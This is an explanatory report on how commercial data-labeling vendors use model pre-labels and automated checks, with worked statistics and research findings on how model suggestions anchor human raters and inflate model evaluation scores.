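# Model pre-labeling and automated quality control in commercial data annotation

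## How labeling work is organized and where models enter it

Data annotation means attaching judgments to raw material, or writing new material, to train or test machine-learning models. The unit of work is a label, which can be a class ("pedestrian"), a rating, a preference between two answers, the outline of an object in an image, or a whole written answer. Raters are paid to produce and check labels. Many work through vendors, companies that sell labels or raters' time to AI developers, while others work in-house at the developers.

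In the simplest arrangement, a person looks at an unlabeled item and chooses a label. In pre-labeling, which is increasingly common, a model first produces a label (the pre-label), and a rater then accepts, changes or rejects it. In automated quality control, a model checks the rater's work or decides which rater should see the item. Both practices save rater time, but they make it harder for a buyer to know how much human judgment went into the labels. A blind label comes from a rater who saw no model output for that item. A rater who approves a model's suggestion may have judged the item just as carefully as a rater working blind, or may have clicked "accept" without much thought, and the finished dataset can look the same either way.

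### One item from instructions to delivery

Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, spends many of her evenings working for Mercor, a San Francisco vendor. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes how her team of 40 contractors writes prompts around fictional cases. For one prompt, a model has to write the social history of a primary-school pupil who needs an individual education plan. The prompt includes notes from interviews with the pupil and the parents, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third fills in further information.

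Before work on such a project starts, someone has to write instructions that define a good label and settle the awkward cases. Writing clear instructions is difficult. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* mentions raters who got conflicting instructions on whether the reflection of a shirt in a mirror counts as a shirt. A communications specialist who spoke to the news site bianet under a changed name said the rubrics also changed constantly while she worked, so two labels from the same project may follow slightly different criteria.

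Next, software places the item in a queue, and on many platforms an algorithm decides who may claim it, based on metrics such as past performance. Privacy International also describes a timer on the platform Remotasks that seems to return an unfinished item to the pool for someone else.

The rater then does the task, which bianet describes as evaluating, correcting or generating data. Tasks can take anywhere from seconds to hours. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature from 凤凰网 on Mercor's contractors, describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project where each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. A reviewer may approve the label, fix it or send it back. If the reviewer and rater disagree, or several raters disagree with one another, the project needs adjudication, either by a vote or by a ruling from someone senior.

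Finally, the vendor delivers the batch and the developer decides whether it was worth the money. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese trade-press feature, model developers have begun to run ablations on the data they buy. They train with and without a batch, compare the results, and blacklist vendors whose data is poor. Although an ablation is a good test of whether data helps, it doesn't reliably show who made it, because a model-written batch might pass as easily as a human-written one.

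### What developers buy and how training uses it

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Most of the data that vendors sell to language-model developers is used after pretraining.

The simplest kind of labeling work is the written demonstration, in which a rater writes an ideal answer to a prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability that the model produces that answer, word by word. The model learns the answer's wording as well as its content, so it matters a lot whether the rater wrote the answer or lightly edited one that another model wrote.

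For a preference pair, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score r. The usual formula links scores to choices like this:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability of choosing either one is 50%. A one-point gap raises the probability of choosing the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a two-point gap raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices likely, giving careless clicks the same weight as considered choices. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward answers that score well.

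Katya's project produced rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. Contractors wrote a prompt, then an ideal answer, then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. A computer can test code by running it, which gives a model clear feedback, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Developers have therefore paid professionals to write rubrics, at a cost that 凤凰网 puts in the billions of dollars.

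Suppose a rubric for Kozak's social history gives 5 points for not inventing a diagnosis, 3 for recording the parents' concerns and 2 for using the medical report. An answer that invents a diagnosis but meets the other two criteria earns 5 of 10 points, or 0.5, which reinforcement learning can use as the reward. A second model commonly does the grading, so a rubric that one expert writes in an afternoon can be used to score many thousands of answers that no expert reads.

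Developers also buy corrections of reasoning steps. A rater finds the point where a worked solution goes wrong, so that training can reward sound steps as well as right answers.

虎嗅网 describes a market that is moving from simple tagging toward tasks, practice environments and verifiers, which are programs or models that check whether a task was done correctly. People in the industry quoted it prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of a user's behavior and around 10,000 yuan for a record of a complete piece of office work. Prices that high create an obvious incentive to let a model do the work. 虎嗅网 also reports rumors of experts lending their names to synthetic data. The human contribution to such labels would be the hardest to determine.

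### Votes, gold items and kappa

Vendors had ways to check raters long before language models, the oldest of which is to ask several people and take the majority answer. If three raters each get 80% of yes-or-no items right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five such raters, it is right about 94% of the time.

That calculation assumes that the raters make errors independently. If all three see the same pre-label, their mistakes will tend to coincide. If two of them accept it, the majority vote returns the model's answer regardless of how the third rater votes.

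Gold items test individual raters. The project mixes in unmarked items whose correct labels it already has and counts how often each rater gets them right. Each rater usually sees only a small number of gold items, so the accuracy estimate is imprecise. If a rater passes 17 of 20, the observed accuracy is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 64% to 95%, which covers both a poor rater and an excellent one. Gold items also require a correct answer, so they are more suitable for "Is there a cyclist in this image?" than for "Which of these two poems is better?", which may not have one.

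Where no correct answer is available, projects often fall back on agreement between raters. Raw agreement flatters people who give the same answer to nearly everything, so statisticians subtract the agreement that chance would produce. The most common measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own overall rate of yeses and noes but handed them out at random. Take two raters who each judge the same 100 chatbot answers:

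| | B: acceptable | B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: acceptable | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| A: unacceptable | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

A and B agree on 85 of the 100 answers, so p_o is 0.85. But A accepts 90% of answers and B accepts 85%, so they would agree by chance at a rate of 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or only about 0.32. If the four cells were 45, 10, 5 and 40, raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70.

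Kappa adjusts agreement between raters for chance, but it doesn't adjust for a shared source or measure whether the labels are correct. Two raters who accept every suggestion from the same model will agree on every item, including those the model got wrong, and their kappa will be 1 as long as the suggestions are not all the same label.

### The four points where a model can enter

A model can write the label before the rater begins. When the label is text, the rater edits the model's draft. The Tech Portal's *More than 200 contract workers cut from Google’s AI development teams* (2025) describes similar work by some of Google's contract raters, whose job included rewriting answers produced by Google's AI systems.

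Models can pre-fill judgments as well as draft text. The rating form might open with "accuracy: 4 out of 5" already selected, and the rater confirms or changes it.

After the rater finishes, a model can check the work by comparing the label with its own, looking for signs that the rater rushed, or acting as a verifier model that accepts or rejects labels outright. Scale AI says on its sales page *RLHF for Large Language Models* that "advanced linting", a programming term for automatic error checking, helps it deliver on complex labeling needs. The page gives no figures for how many bad labels the checks catch or how many good ones they flag, so it is evidence only that Scale advertises such a tool.

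The fourth point is routing, in which a model estimates how hard an item is and software sends it to an ordinary rater, an expert or no person. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that employs raters for Google, lists "Active Learning for Annotation" among its products on Snowflake's *GlobalLogic Corp. UK Ltd* page. Active learning usually means that a model picks out the items whose labels would improve it most, often the ones it is least sure about. It is unknown whether GlobalLogic uses the product on Google's work. Items sent to no person are accepted automatically and enter the dataset without human review. The vendor Micro1 already sells such data, including automatic descriptions of videos, according to Inc. Russia, which cites TechCrunch.

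Mercor also has a model interview its applicants. Its chief executive says the company spends three times as much on running models (inference) as on employee salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). How much of that inference spending goes to drafting or checking labels is unknown.

### Who does the work

Scale AI was the most prominent labeling company until June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of it for $14.3 billion. Google and OpenAI then stopped working with Scale because a rival owned nearly half of it, according to Exame's *Fundada por bolsistas, startup de IA já vale US$ 10 bilhões* (2025). Forbes estimates that Surge AI, which also runs the platform DataAnnotation, is worth about $24 billion. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, and its chief executive claims $3 billion in annualized gross revenue,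 according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*.

These figures are not equally reliable. Share sales, funding rounds and lawsuits leave records. For example, bianet reports that Scale agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid waiting time, misclassified contractors and screen monitoring, although a settlement is not a finding of fact. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes a financial document, obtained by The Information, that puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. About 91% of that revenue came from developers of foundation models, and contractors receive roughly two-thirds of Mercor's revenue.

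Other numbers are the company's own claims. Mercor says that it pays contractors more than $4 million a day, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts the number of contractors at 30,000. The payment figure is roughly consistent with the $2 billion annual rate that Mercor reached in June. Two-thirds of that rate is about $1.3 billion, and $4 million a day is about $1.5 billion a year. Mercor also says that it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants. That may well be true, but an acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the labels are wrong.

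Worker testimony has the opposite weakness. It is detailed and firsthand, but it comes from a few people, often under changed names, and nobody can tell how typical they are. Bianet's communications specialist saw her client sharply cut the time allowed per task and withhold pay for tasks that ran over. If this is common, it matters for pre-labeling, because a rater with less time has more reason to accept a model's label. Raters can also rarely say what happens to their labels. Katya's managers referred to the buyer only as "the client," and Privacy International cites Kenyan raters whose projects had code names such as "Crab Generation."

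### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

Developers also run their own rater teams, though another company may employ the raters. Google, for example, has used raters from GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company. Google began building a team of "super raters" in 2023 and recruited writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025). They assessed and rewrote answers for the Gemini chatbot and for the AI summaries in Google Search. The Tech Portal reports that raters GlobalLogic hired directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those from staffing agencies often earned $18 to $22 for identical work.

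Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on internal guidance that TechCrunch saw, reports that until December 2024 raters could skip prompts far outside their expertise. New guidance that month told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Skipping had been a crude way for raters to route items themselves, and one contractor objected that the purpose of skipping was to pass the item to someone better suited to it. Google answered that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and in aggregate help to measure how well its systems work.

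In August 2025 more than 200 of the contractors lost their jobs. WIRED broke the story the next month and reported that Google had been developing a model to rate AI responses, and that some raters feared they were training their own replacement. Tom's Hardware, summarizing the report, cautions that it is unclear whether the model was mature enough to take over. Many of the workers instead attributed the layoffs to their complaints about pay, and two filed cases with the National Labor Relations Board. One rater who asked for a reason was told only that the project was ramping down. The layoffs are therefore weak evidence that an automatic rater had replaced anyone. The reported plan still matters because a model trained on raters' judgments could later score the remaining raters or pre-fill their forms.

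Google said of the layoffs that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Developers publish very little about this stage of their work. Google's total number of AI contractors is not public; The Nation (2025) had only an estimate of up to 12,000, across seven to ten firms, from someone who had been working with the GlobalLogic raters. Fairwork, a research project cited by Privacy International, found that none of the microwork platforms it examined told workers how tasks were allocated or when algorithms allocated them. Google, Scale and Mercor do not say in any of the statements quoted here what share of their labels began as a model's output.

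## Whether to show raters a model's label first

A project with a reasonably good model can use the model's labels as they are, have raters review them, or have raters label the data without seeing them. Review can make the labels worse, because raters change correct labels as well as wrong ones.

### When review improves the labels

Suppose the model is right on a share a of the items. Undercorrection means accepting a wrong pre-label, and overcorrection means rejecting a correct one. Let o be the overcorrection rate, the share of correct pre-labels that the rater rejects. Let d be the detection rate, the share of wrong pre-labels that the rater catches, which equals one minus the undercorrection rate. Finally, let c be the share of caught errors that the rater replaces with the right label. Then:

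final accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)dc

The first term counts the correct pre-labels that survive review, and the second counts the wrong ones that the rater repairs. Review improves on the raw pre-labels only if the repairs outnumber the correct labels that it spoils:

(1 − a)dc > ao

Take 1,000 items and a model that gets 900 of them right. The rater catches 60% of the errors and repairs every one she catches, but she also rejects 10% of the correct pre-labels. She repairs 60 labels and spoils 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. (This assumes that each item has only one right answer, so that changing a correct label always makes it wrong.)

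Rearranging the condition shows that this rater helps only if the model's accuracy is below dc / (dc + o), or about 86%. She would raise label accuracy from 70% to 81% with a weak model, but lower it from 98% to about 89% with a strong one. In practice, her rates would probably change with the model. A rater who sees nearly all correct suggestions may stop rejecting them, but may also stop catching the errors. Rates measured with a weak model therefore shouldn't be reused for a strong one.

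Buyers also have to compare review with blind labeling. If the same rater would get 84% of the items right without help, her reviewed labels would be three points more accurate than her blind labels but three points less accurate than the model's own. In that case, a buyer who only wants accurate labels should use the model's labels without review, and one who wants independent human judgment should pay for blind labels.

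### When review saves time

The average time to review an item is the time to check it plus the time to repair it if the rater rejects it:

review time = checking time + [ao + (1 − a)d] × repair time

The bracketed term is the share of pre-labels the rater rejects, 15% in the example. If checking a pre-label takes 20 seconds and repairing a rejected one takes another 40, the rater spends an average of 26 seconds per item. If labeling from scratch takes 45 seconds, pre-labels save 42% of the rater's time.

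Checking the label takes up most of those 26 seconds. Halving the model's error rate to 5% would reduce the average only to 25 seconds. Pre-labeling therefore saves the most time when a label is slow to make but quick to check, such as the outline of an object in an image. It saves little time if a proper check requires reading the same long document that a blind rater would read, unless the rater skips the reading.

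Pre-labels have brought modest gains in recent studies of text annotation. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, had experts extract details of events from news reports. The experts adopted 60% of the details a model suggested, and extraction took 25% less time. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) covers a harder task, in which raters mark the situation a sentence describes and the role of each participant. Pre-labels reduced the time per sentence only slightly, and the study concludes that saving time is not the best argument for using them.

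### The Penn Treebank and an early warning

The evidence for pre-labels is much older than language models. In 1993 Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz described how they built the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English in which each word has a part-of-speech tag, such as "adjective." To compare two methods at the start of the project, they had four raters with graduate training in linguistics each tag four texts by hand, then correct an automatic tagger's output on four others.

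| | Tagging by hand | Correcting the tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Disagreement between raters | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Error rate | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The tagger alone got 9.6% of the tags wrong, so the reviewed labels were more accurate than both the raw pre-labels and the blind labels. (Marcus and colleagues later give 5.4% for the corrected text, apparently by mistake, since that is their figure for hand tagging.) The accuracy formula implies that, to cut errors from 9.6% to 4.0%, the raters repaired at least 58% of the wrong tags and spoiled at most 4.4% of the correct ones. They were at least about as good at catching errors as the rater in the worked example, and they overcorrected less than half as often.

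The comparison probably overstates the benefit of pre-labels a little. Every rater tagged by hand before correcting pre-labels, so practice may have improved the correction results, and their training included 15 hours of correcting but only 6 of tagging. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) also notes that the tagger was trained on the Brown Corpus. The test texts came from the same corpus, and the answer key was a converted and hand-corrected version of its tags. Any quirk of the corpus that remained in the key would have favored raters who left the tagger's suggestions unchanged.

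Fort and Sagot tested how accurate a tagger must be before it helps raters. They trained eight versions on between 10 and about 38,000 sentences, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%, and gave the output to two raters. With the best version, one rater's time for ten sentences fell from about 7.5 minutes to 2.5, and the other's from 11.5 to 2.5. A version trained on only 50 sentences, with 81.6% accuracy, saved about as much time as the best one. Their explanation is that reading takes the same time whatever the quality of the tags, while correction time grows with the number of errors, so reading takes up most of the time once errors are fairly rare.

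*First Results in a Study Evaluating Pre-annotation and Correction Propagation* (Felt et al., 2012) found similar thresholds for raters who analyzed classical Syriac. Pre-labels improved accuracy when at least 60% of them were correct, and speed when at least 80% were. Both studies used short grammatical tags, so these thresholds may not hold for labels that take ten minutes to correct.

Fort and Sagot base their warning on the better of their two raters. Without pre-labels, this rater tagged 98.1% of the words in 25 sentences correctly. With pre-labels from the 81.6%-accurate tagger, the rater's accuracy on the same sentences fell to 95.8%, or about 12 more mistakes in 523 words. Fort and Sagot thought these mistakes were so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them. With the best tagger, this rater's accuracy barely changed (98.4% without pre-labels, 98.2% with them),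 and the weaker rater's rose from 94.1% to 97.1%. Two raters are far too few to show how common such lapses are, but both said they concentrated more without pre-labels.

The better rater's errors were more scattered without pre-labels, but with the best tagger's output they tended to follow the tagger's recurring error of labeling past participles as adjectives. Chance-corrected agreement between the raters rose from 0.947 to 0.983. Some of that rise came from the weaker rater's improvement, but shared errors would also raise agreement.

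Later studies of sentence structure disagree about how serious this is. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied raters who edited the output of a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another. The parser's suggestions clearly pulled the raters' judgments toward them, an effect called anchoring, and the edited labels were worse than labels people made without the parser. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) found no loss of quality in Czech. Their raters linked 96.5% of words correctly with or without pre-labels, and were faster and more consistent with them. The parser alone linked about 93% correctly on similar text, so the raters repaired many of its errors.

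### Which errors reviewers miss

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on how people review suggestions. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value for a given year and "scope," an accounting category such as direct emissions or purchased electricity. The researchers told the workers that the value came from an AI and asked whether it was correct. They had written the values themselves so that they could plant errors of known types.

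They randomly assigned participants to eight conditions, made up of three yes-or-no variations:

- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Participants who rejected a suggestion either had to type the right value or didn't.
- Participants either could or couldn't win a bonus of £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, for being among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted toward the results. Four of them had wrong suggestions and three had correct ones.

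Participants caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of digit errors, such as two swapped numerals, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the task's rules to notice. On one table, the suggestion was correct, but recognizing this took specialist knowledge of how companies account for electricity, and only 21% of participants got it right.

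Whether review is worthwhile depends heavily on these rates. With a 90% accurate model and perfect repairs, the highest acceptable overcorrection rate is 9.1% if all the model's errors are digit errors, but 3.4% if they are all rule errors. A better model's errors may also be harder to detect, in which case a detection rate measured on the old model would be too high.

Requiring a typed correction made participants reject fewer suggestions. Beck and colleagues emphasize that participants accepted more wrong values, but participants also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and there was no difference in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. Accuracy here means the share of suggestions that participants rightly accepted or rejected, so it doesn't measure whether the values they typed were right.

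The requirement might help in a real project. More than half of the scored suggestions in the study were wrong, so missed errors counted heavily. With a 90% accurate model, correct pre-labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so a small fall in overcorrection could outweigh a larger rise in undercorrection. For projects that want to avoid the effect, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of raters judge the pre-labels and another repair the rejected ones.

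The same imbalance matters for their finding about attitudes. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favorable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Attitude predicted performance better than demographic factors did.

Skeptical raters aren't necessarily the better hires, because trusting raters can be more accurate when the model is usually right. For example, a skeptical rater might catch 80% of errors and reject 20% of correct pre-labels, while a trusting one catches 60% and rejects 5%. On the experiment's mix of three correct suggestions to four wrong ones, the skeptical rater would be right 80% of the time and the trusting rater 75%. With a 90% accurate model, the skeptical rater would still be right 80% of the time, but the trusting rater would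 be right 91.5% of the time.

Neither the bonus nor the early errors had a meaningful effect. The bonus was small and most people could expect to miss it, so the result is weak evidence about stronger incentives. Ten tables may also be too few for fatigue to show. Time spent was no help in spotting missed errors, because participants averaged 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones.

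Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so their experiment shows which errors reviewers miss, but not whether the same people would have done better without them.

### What to measure in a pilot

A pilot should include a blind control arm, in which raters label a random share of items without pre-labels. Mikulová and colleagues offer a good design. Two pairs of raters labeled eight texts of 1,250 words. For each text, one pair worked from pre-labels and the other from scratch, and the pairs swapped roles from text to text. Each rater therefore tried both methods without labeling any text twice.

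The experts who write the answer key should not see the pre-labels. Berzak and colleagues found that using an edited version of a parser's output as the answer key leads to an overestimate of the parser's accuracy. Such a key would also make raters who accept every pre-label look better than they are.

| Measurement | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Model accuracy (a) | Compare the raw pre-labels with the key |
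| Blind accuracy | Compare the control arm with the key |
| Overcorrection rate (o) | Count the correct pre-labels that raters rejected |
| Detection rate (d) | Count the wrong pre-labels that raters rejected, separately for each type of error |
| Repair rate (c) | Count how many of those rejections ended in the right label |
| Times | Log checking, repair and labeling from scratch separately |

Estimating the detection rate takes the most data. If the model is 90% accurate, 500 reviewed items contain only about 50 errors, and if raters catch 60% of those, the true rate could easily be between 46% and 74%. Estimating it to within five points would take about 3,700 items. Planting extra errors reduces the number of items needed, but raters who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be in the real job.

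Subjective labels have no answer key, so for these the pilot should compare how often raters choose each label with and without the model's suggestion, because suggestions can shift the whole distribution of labels.

A project can also show raters the model's label after they have made their own judgment. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labeling what a text reveals about its speaker, did this, and the model sometimes caught things raters had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. This order keeps a blind label for every item but gives up the time savings of pre-labeling.

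Suppose that in a pilot the model is 92% accurate, the overcorrection rate is 3%, the detection rate is 55% and the repair rate is 90%. Reviewed labels would then be 93.2% accurate. If checking takes 24 seconds and repair takes another 50, review averages about 28 seconds per item. Blind raters in the same pilot take 60 seconds per item and reach 94%.

Review would be 0.8 points less accurate than blind labeling but take less than half the time, which may be worthwhile for training data. However, it would yield only 1.2 more correct labels per 100 items than the raw model, for 46 minutes of work. At about 38 minutes of rater time per extra correct label, some projects would do better to use that time for blind labeling of the items that are hardest for the model. Labels used to test the same model should all be blind, because anchored raters would inflate its score.

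## Pre-filled ratings and how they pull raters' judgments

Many of the ratings that developers buy have no single correct answer. One careful rater may find a chatbot's reply helpful while another finds it patronizing, and both can defend their view. If the form opens with "helpful" already selected, and a rater who would have chosen "patronizing" on her own accepts it, the dataset records the model's rating instead of her opinion. This happens even though "helpful" isn't an error in the way that a wrong figure from a table would be.

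Neither gold items nor agreement scores can reveal this loss. It only shows up in a comparison with raters who worked blind.

### Two hundred quotes, with and without suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara made that comparison with 350 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). Their main material was 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Community workers had written 20 labels for these conversations, such as "mistrust or skepticism" of vaccines, and a quote could have several labels or none. Five crowdworkers labeled each quote in each condition, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

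One group of workers saw no suggestions. A second saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4 under each quote, and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from an AI. For a fourth group, the form highlighted the suggested options. Schroeder and colleagues also repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and again with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston. Each worker took part in only one condition.

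The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the workers also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions.

| Votes needed for a label | Workers who saw no suggestions | Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimous support was highest, at 38%, when the form highlighted the suggestions. Llama's list had a somewhat weaker effect, with 65% of its labels receiving three votes.

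Assisted workers rated the suggestions 1.24 on average on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 2 (helpful overall), and most assisted groups reported more confidence in their work. They did about as well as unassisted workers on hidden comprehension questions. However, Schroeder and colleagues had chosen those questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answers, so passing them rules out random clicking, but workers may still have deferred to the suggestions on harder quotes.

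The suggestions saved no time. Workers who saw no suggestions averaged 54 seconds per quote, compared with 66 seconds for those who saw highlighted options and 78 for those who saw the plain list. But the assisted workers also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. If that took 12 seconds, it would explain the whole gap for highlighted options and half the gap for the list, so the experiment doesn't establish that suggestions slow people down.

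The suggestions also made New Yorkers seem more likely to base vaccine decisions on data. Workers who did not see GPT-4's list applied the label "basing decisions on data" to only 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of three personal motives for these decisions. Workers who saw the list applied it to 19, enough to tie for second place. A health department using the assisted labels might well overestimate how effective appeals to evidence would be.

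The assisted labels may have been more accurate. Someone scanning 20 options can easily miss a passing mention of data, and a suggestion might help them notice it. Alternatively, Schroeder and colleagues suggest, the model may understand some labels differently from people. Without an answer key, the experiment can't show how often suggestions helped workers notice something they had missed and how often workers just deferred to them.

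### Inflated scores for the model

Developers often test a model against people's labels, so letting people see the model's suggestions before they label can inflate its score. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 by F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that people also chose with the share of people's labels that the model found. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels of workers who saw no suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers had seen Llama's suggestions.

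The inflation was uneven. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for "health education and support" but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of life after the pandemic. The inflation tended to be greatest where the model and the blind workers disagreed most, so an answer key made by reviewing the model's labels would hide the labels that most needed attention.

Berzak and colleagues had found the same problem in grammar when they compared two parsers, Turbo and RBG, on 360 sentences by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis by hand and a second reviewed it, while two others each reviewed a different parser's output. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis. This gave three answer keys, and the table shows the share of words that each parser linked and labeled correctly according to each key.

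| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysis, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers were nearly tied on the human key, but each led by about four points on the key that began as its own output. A buyer who used either of those two keys to choose a parser would have picked the one that produced that key's pre-labels.

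Each parser also gained two or three points on the other parser's key, because the two shared some tendencies. Pre-labels from a third model therefore don't guarantee a neutral test. The same may be true of language models, since Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better (an F1 of 0.62) than either matched the blind workers' labels.

Unlike Schroeder and colleagues, Berzak and colleagues could check whether the assisted labels were better. For each sentence, a fifth student who hadn't worked on it ranked the versions where they differed, without knowing where each came from. These judges preferred the human key to the Turbo key about 62% to 64% of the time, and to the RBG key by a slightly smaller margin.

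Most of the harm came from suggestions that only one parser had made. When a reviewer had approved one of these, the judges preferred the human version in 74% to 85% of cases. When both parsers had made the same suggestion, they preferred it in only 52% to 58%. A project with two models could show a suggestion only where the models agree and have raters label the other items without one.

The students had trained for two months and labeled sentences for five more, but this experience didn't prevent anchoring. The human key wasn't entirely free of anchoring either, because its reviewers started from another student's analysis. The experiment therefore compares the influence of a parser's mistakes with that of a fellow student's.

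### A milder result from video

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Eighteen university volunteers divided surveillance-style videos into events and marked each as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labeled five videos from scratch and five with a model's suggested segments on the timeline. Across the 180 sessions, the suggestions cut the average session time from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23%.

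Agreement between pairs of volunteers rose from 0.62 to 0.67 when they had suggestions, on a measure that corrects for chance. But their agreement with the consensus of everyone who labeled the same video hardly changed (0.63 without suggestions, 0.64 with them). Of the suggested segments, volunteers accepted only 24% unchanged and relabeled half. The suggestions mainly brought volunteers' start and end times closer together, while the variety of event labels stayed about the same.

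Much of the difference in speed comes from the tasks themselves. Marking the start and end of an event takes effort that a roughly correct suggestion can save, but ticking a box takes so little that a suggested tag mostly gives the rater something else to read.

The volunteers may also have been freer to disagree with the model. *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that volunteers had to watch each video in full before they began and copy any suggestion they wanted to use into their own workspace. This gave them time to form a view and meant that accepting the model's answer took some effort.

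But the video study was also less able to detect a pull, because it compared volunteers' labels with a consensus of all six people who had labeled each video, three of whom had seen the model's suggestions. Suppose those three follow the model and call a clip "abnormal," while the three blind volunteers favor "normal" by two to one. The consensus is then "abnormal," by four votes to two. All three assisted volunteers match it, but only one blind volunteer does, because the suggestions influenced the consensus as well as the individual labels. A consensus of the blind volunteers alone would have been a better reference.

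Every volunteer labeled some videos with suggestions and some from scratch, and half started with suggestions. That half may have carried the model's way of dividing events into their later, unassisted labeling. The study is good evidence that suggestions save time in marking events, but weak evidence that they don't change people's judgments.

### Measuring the pull with a blind control arm

A project can measure how much pre-filled ratings influence its raters by hiding them for a control group of items. The model still has to rate those items, so that the project can compare how often raters choose the model's rating when they can see it and when they can't.

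Suppose that raters match the suggestion on 60% of items when it is hidden and 84% when it is visible. In a simple model, a rater adopts a visible suggestion with probability α and otherwise answers as she would have done blind. With b as the blind match rate and s as the match rate when the suggestion is visible:

s = α + (1 − α)b

α = (s − b) / (1 − b) = (0.84 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.60

Under these assumptions, raters adopt 60 of every 100 suggestions and judge the other 40 items themselves, agreeing with the model on 24 of those, for 84 matches in total. The suggestions change only 24 of the 60 adopted labels, because raters would have chosen the other 36 anyway. But if the vendor sells all 100 labels as independent human judgments, that description is true of only 40.

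Adoption needn't be careless, because a rater may think about a suggestion and find it persuasive. The estimate also assumes that suggestions never push anyone away. If 5% of the raters who would have matched the model blind reject its suggestion out of suspicion, the share of would-be dissenters who switch to the model's answer must be higher than 60%:

(0.84 − 0.95 × 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.675

Estimating α precisely takes a fair amount of data. With 200 independent labels in each arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 72%. With 1,000 in each, it narrows to between 53% and 66%. Repeated labels from the same few raters provide less information than the same number of independent labels.

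An acceptance rate alone can't replace the blind arm. For example, the 60% acceptance rate that Gu and colleagues reported for their experts includes details the experts might have found without help.

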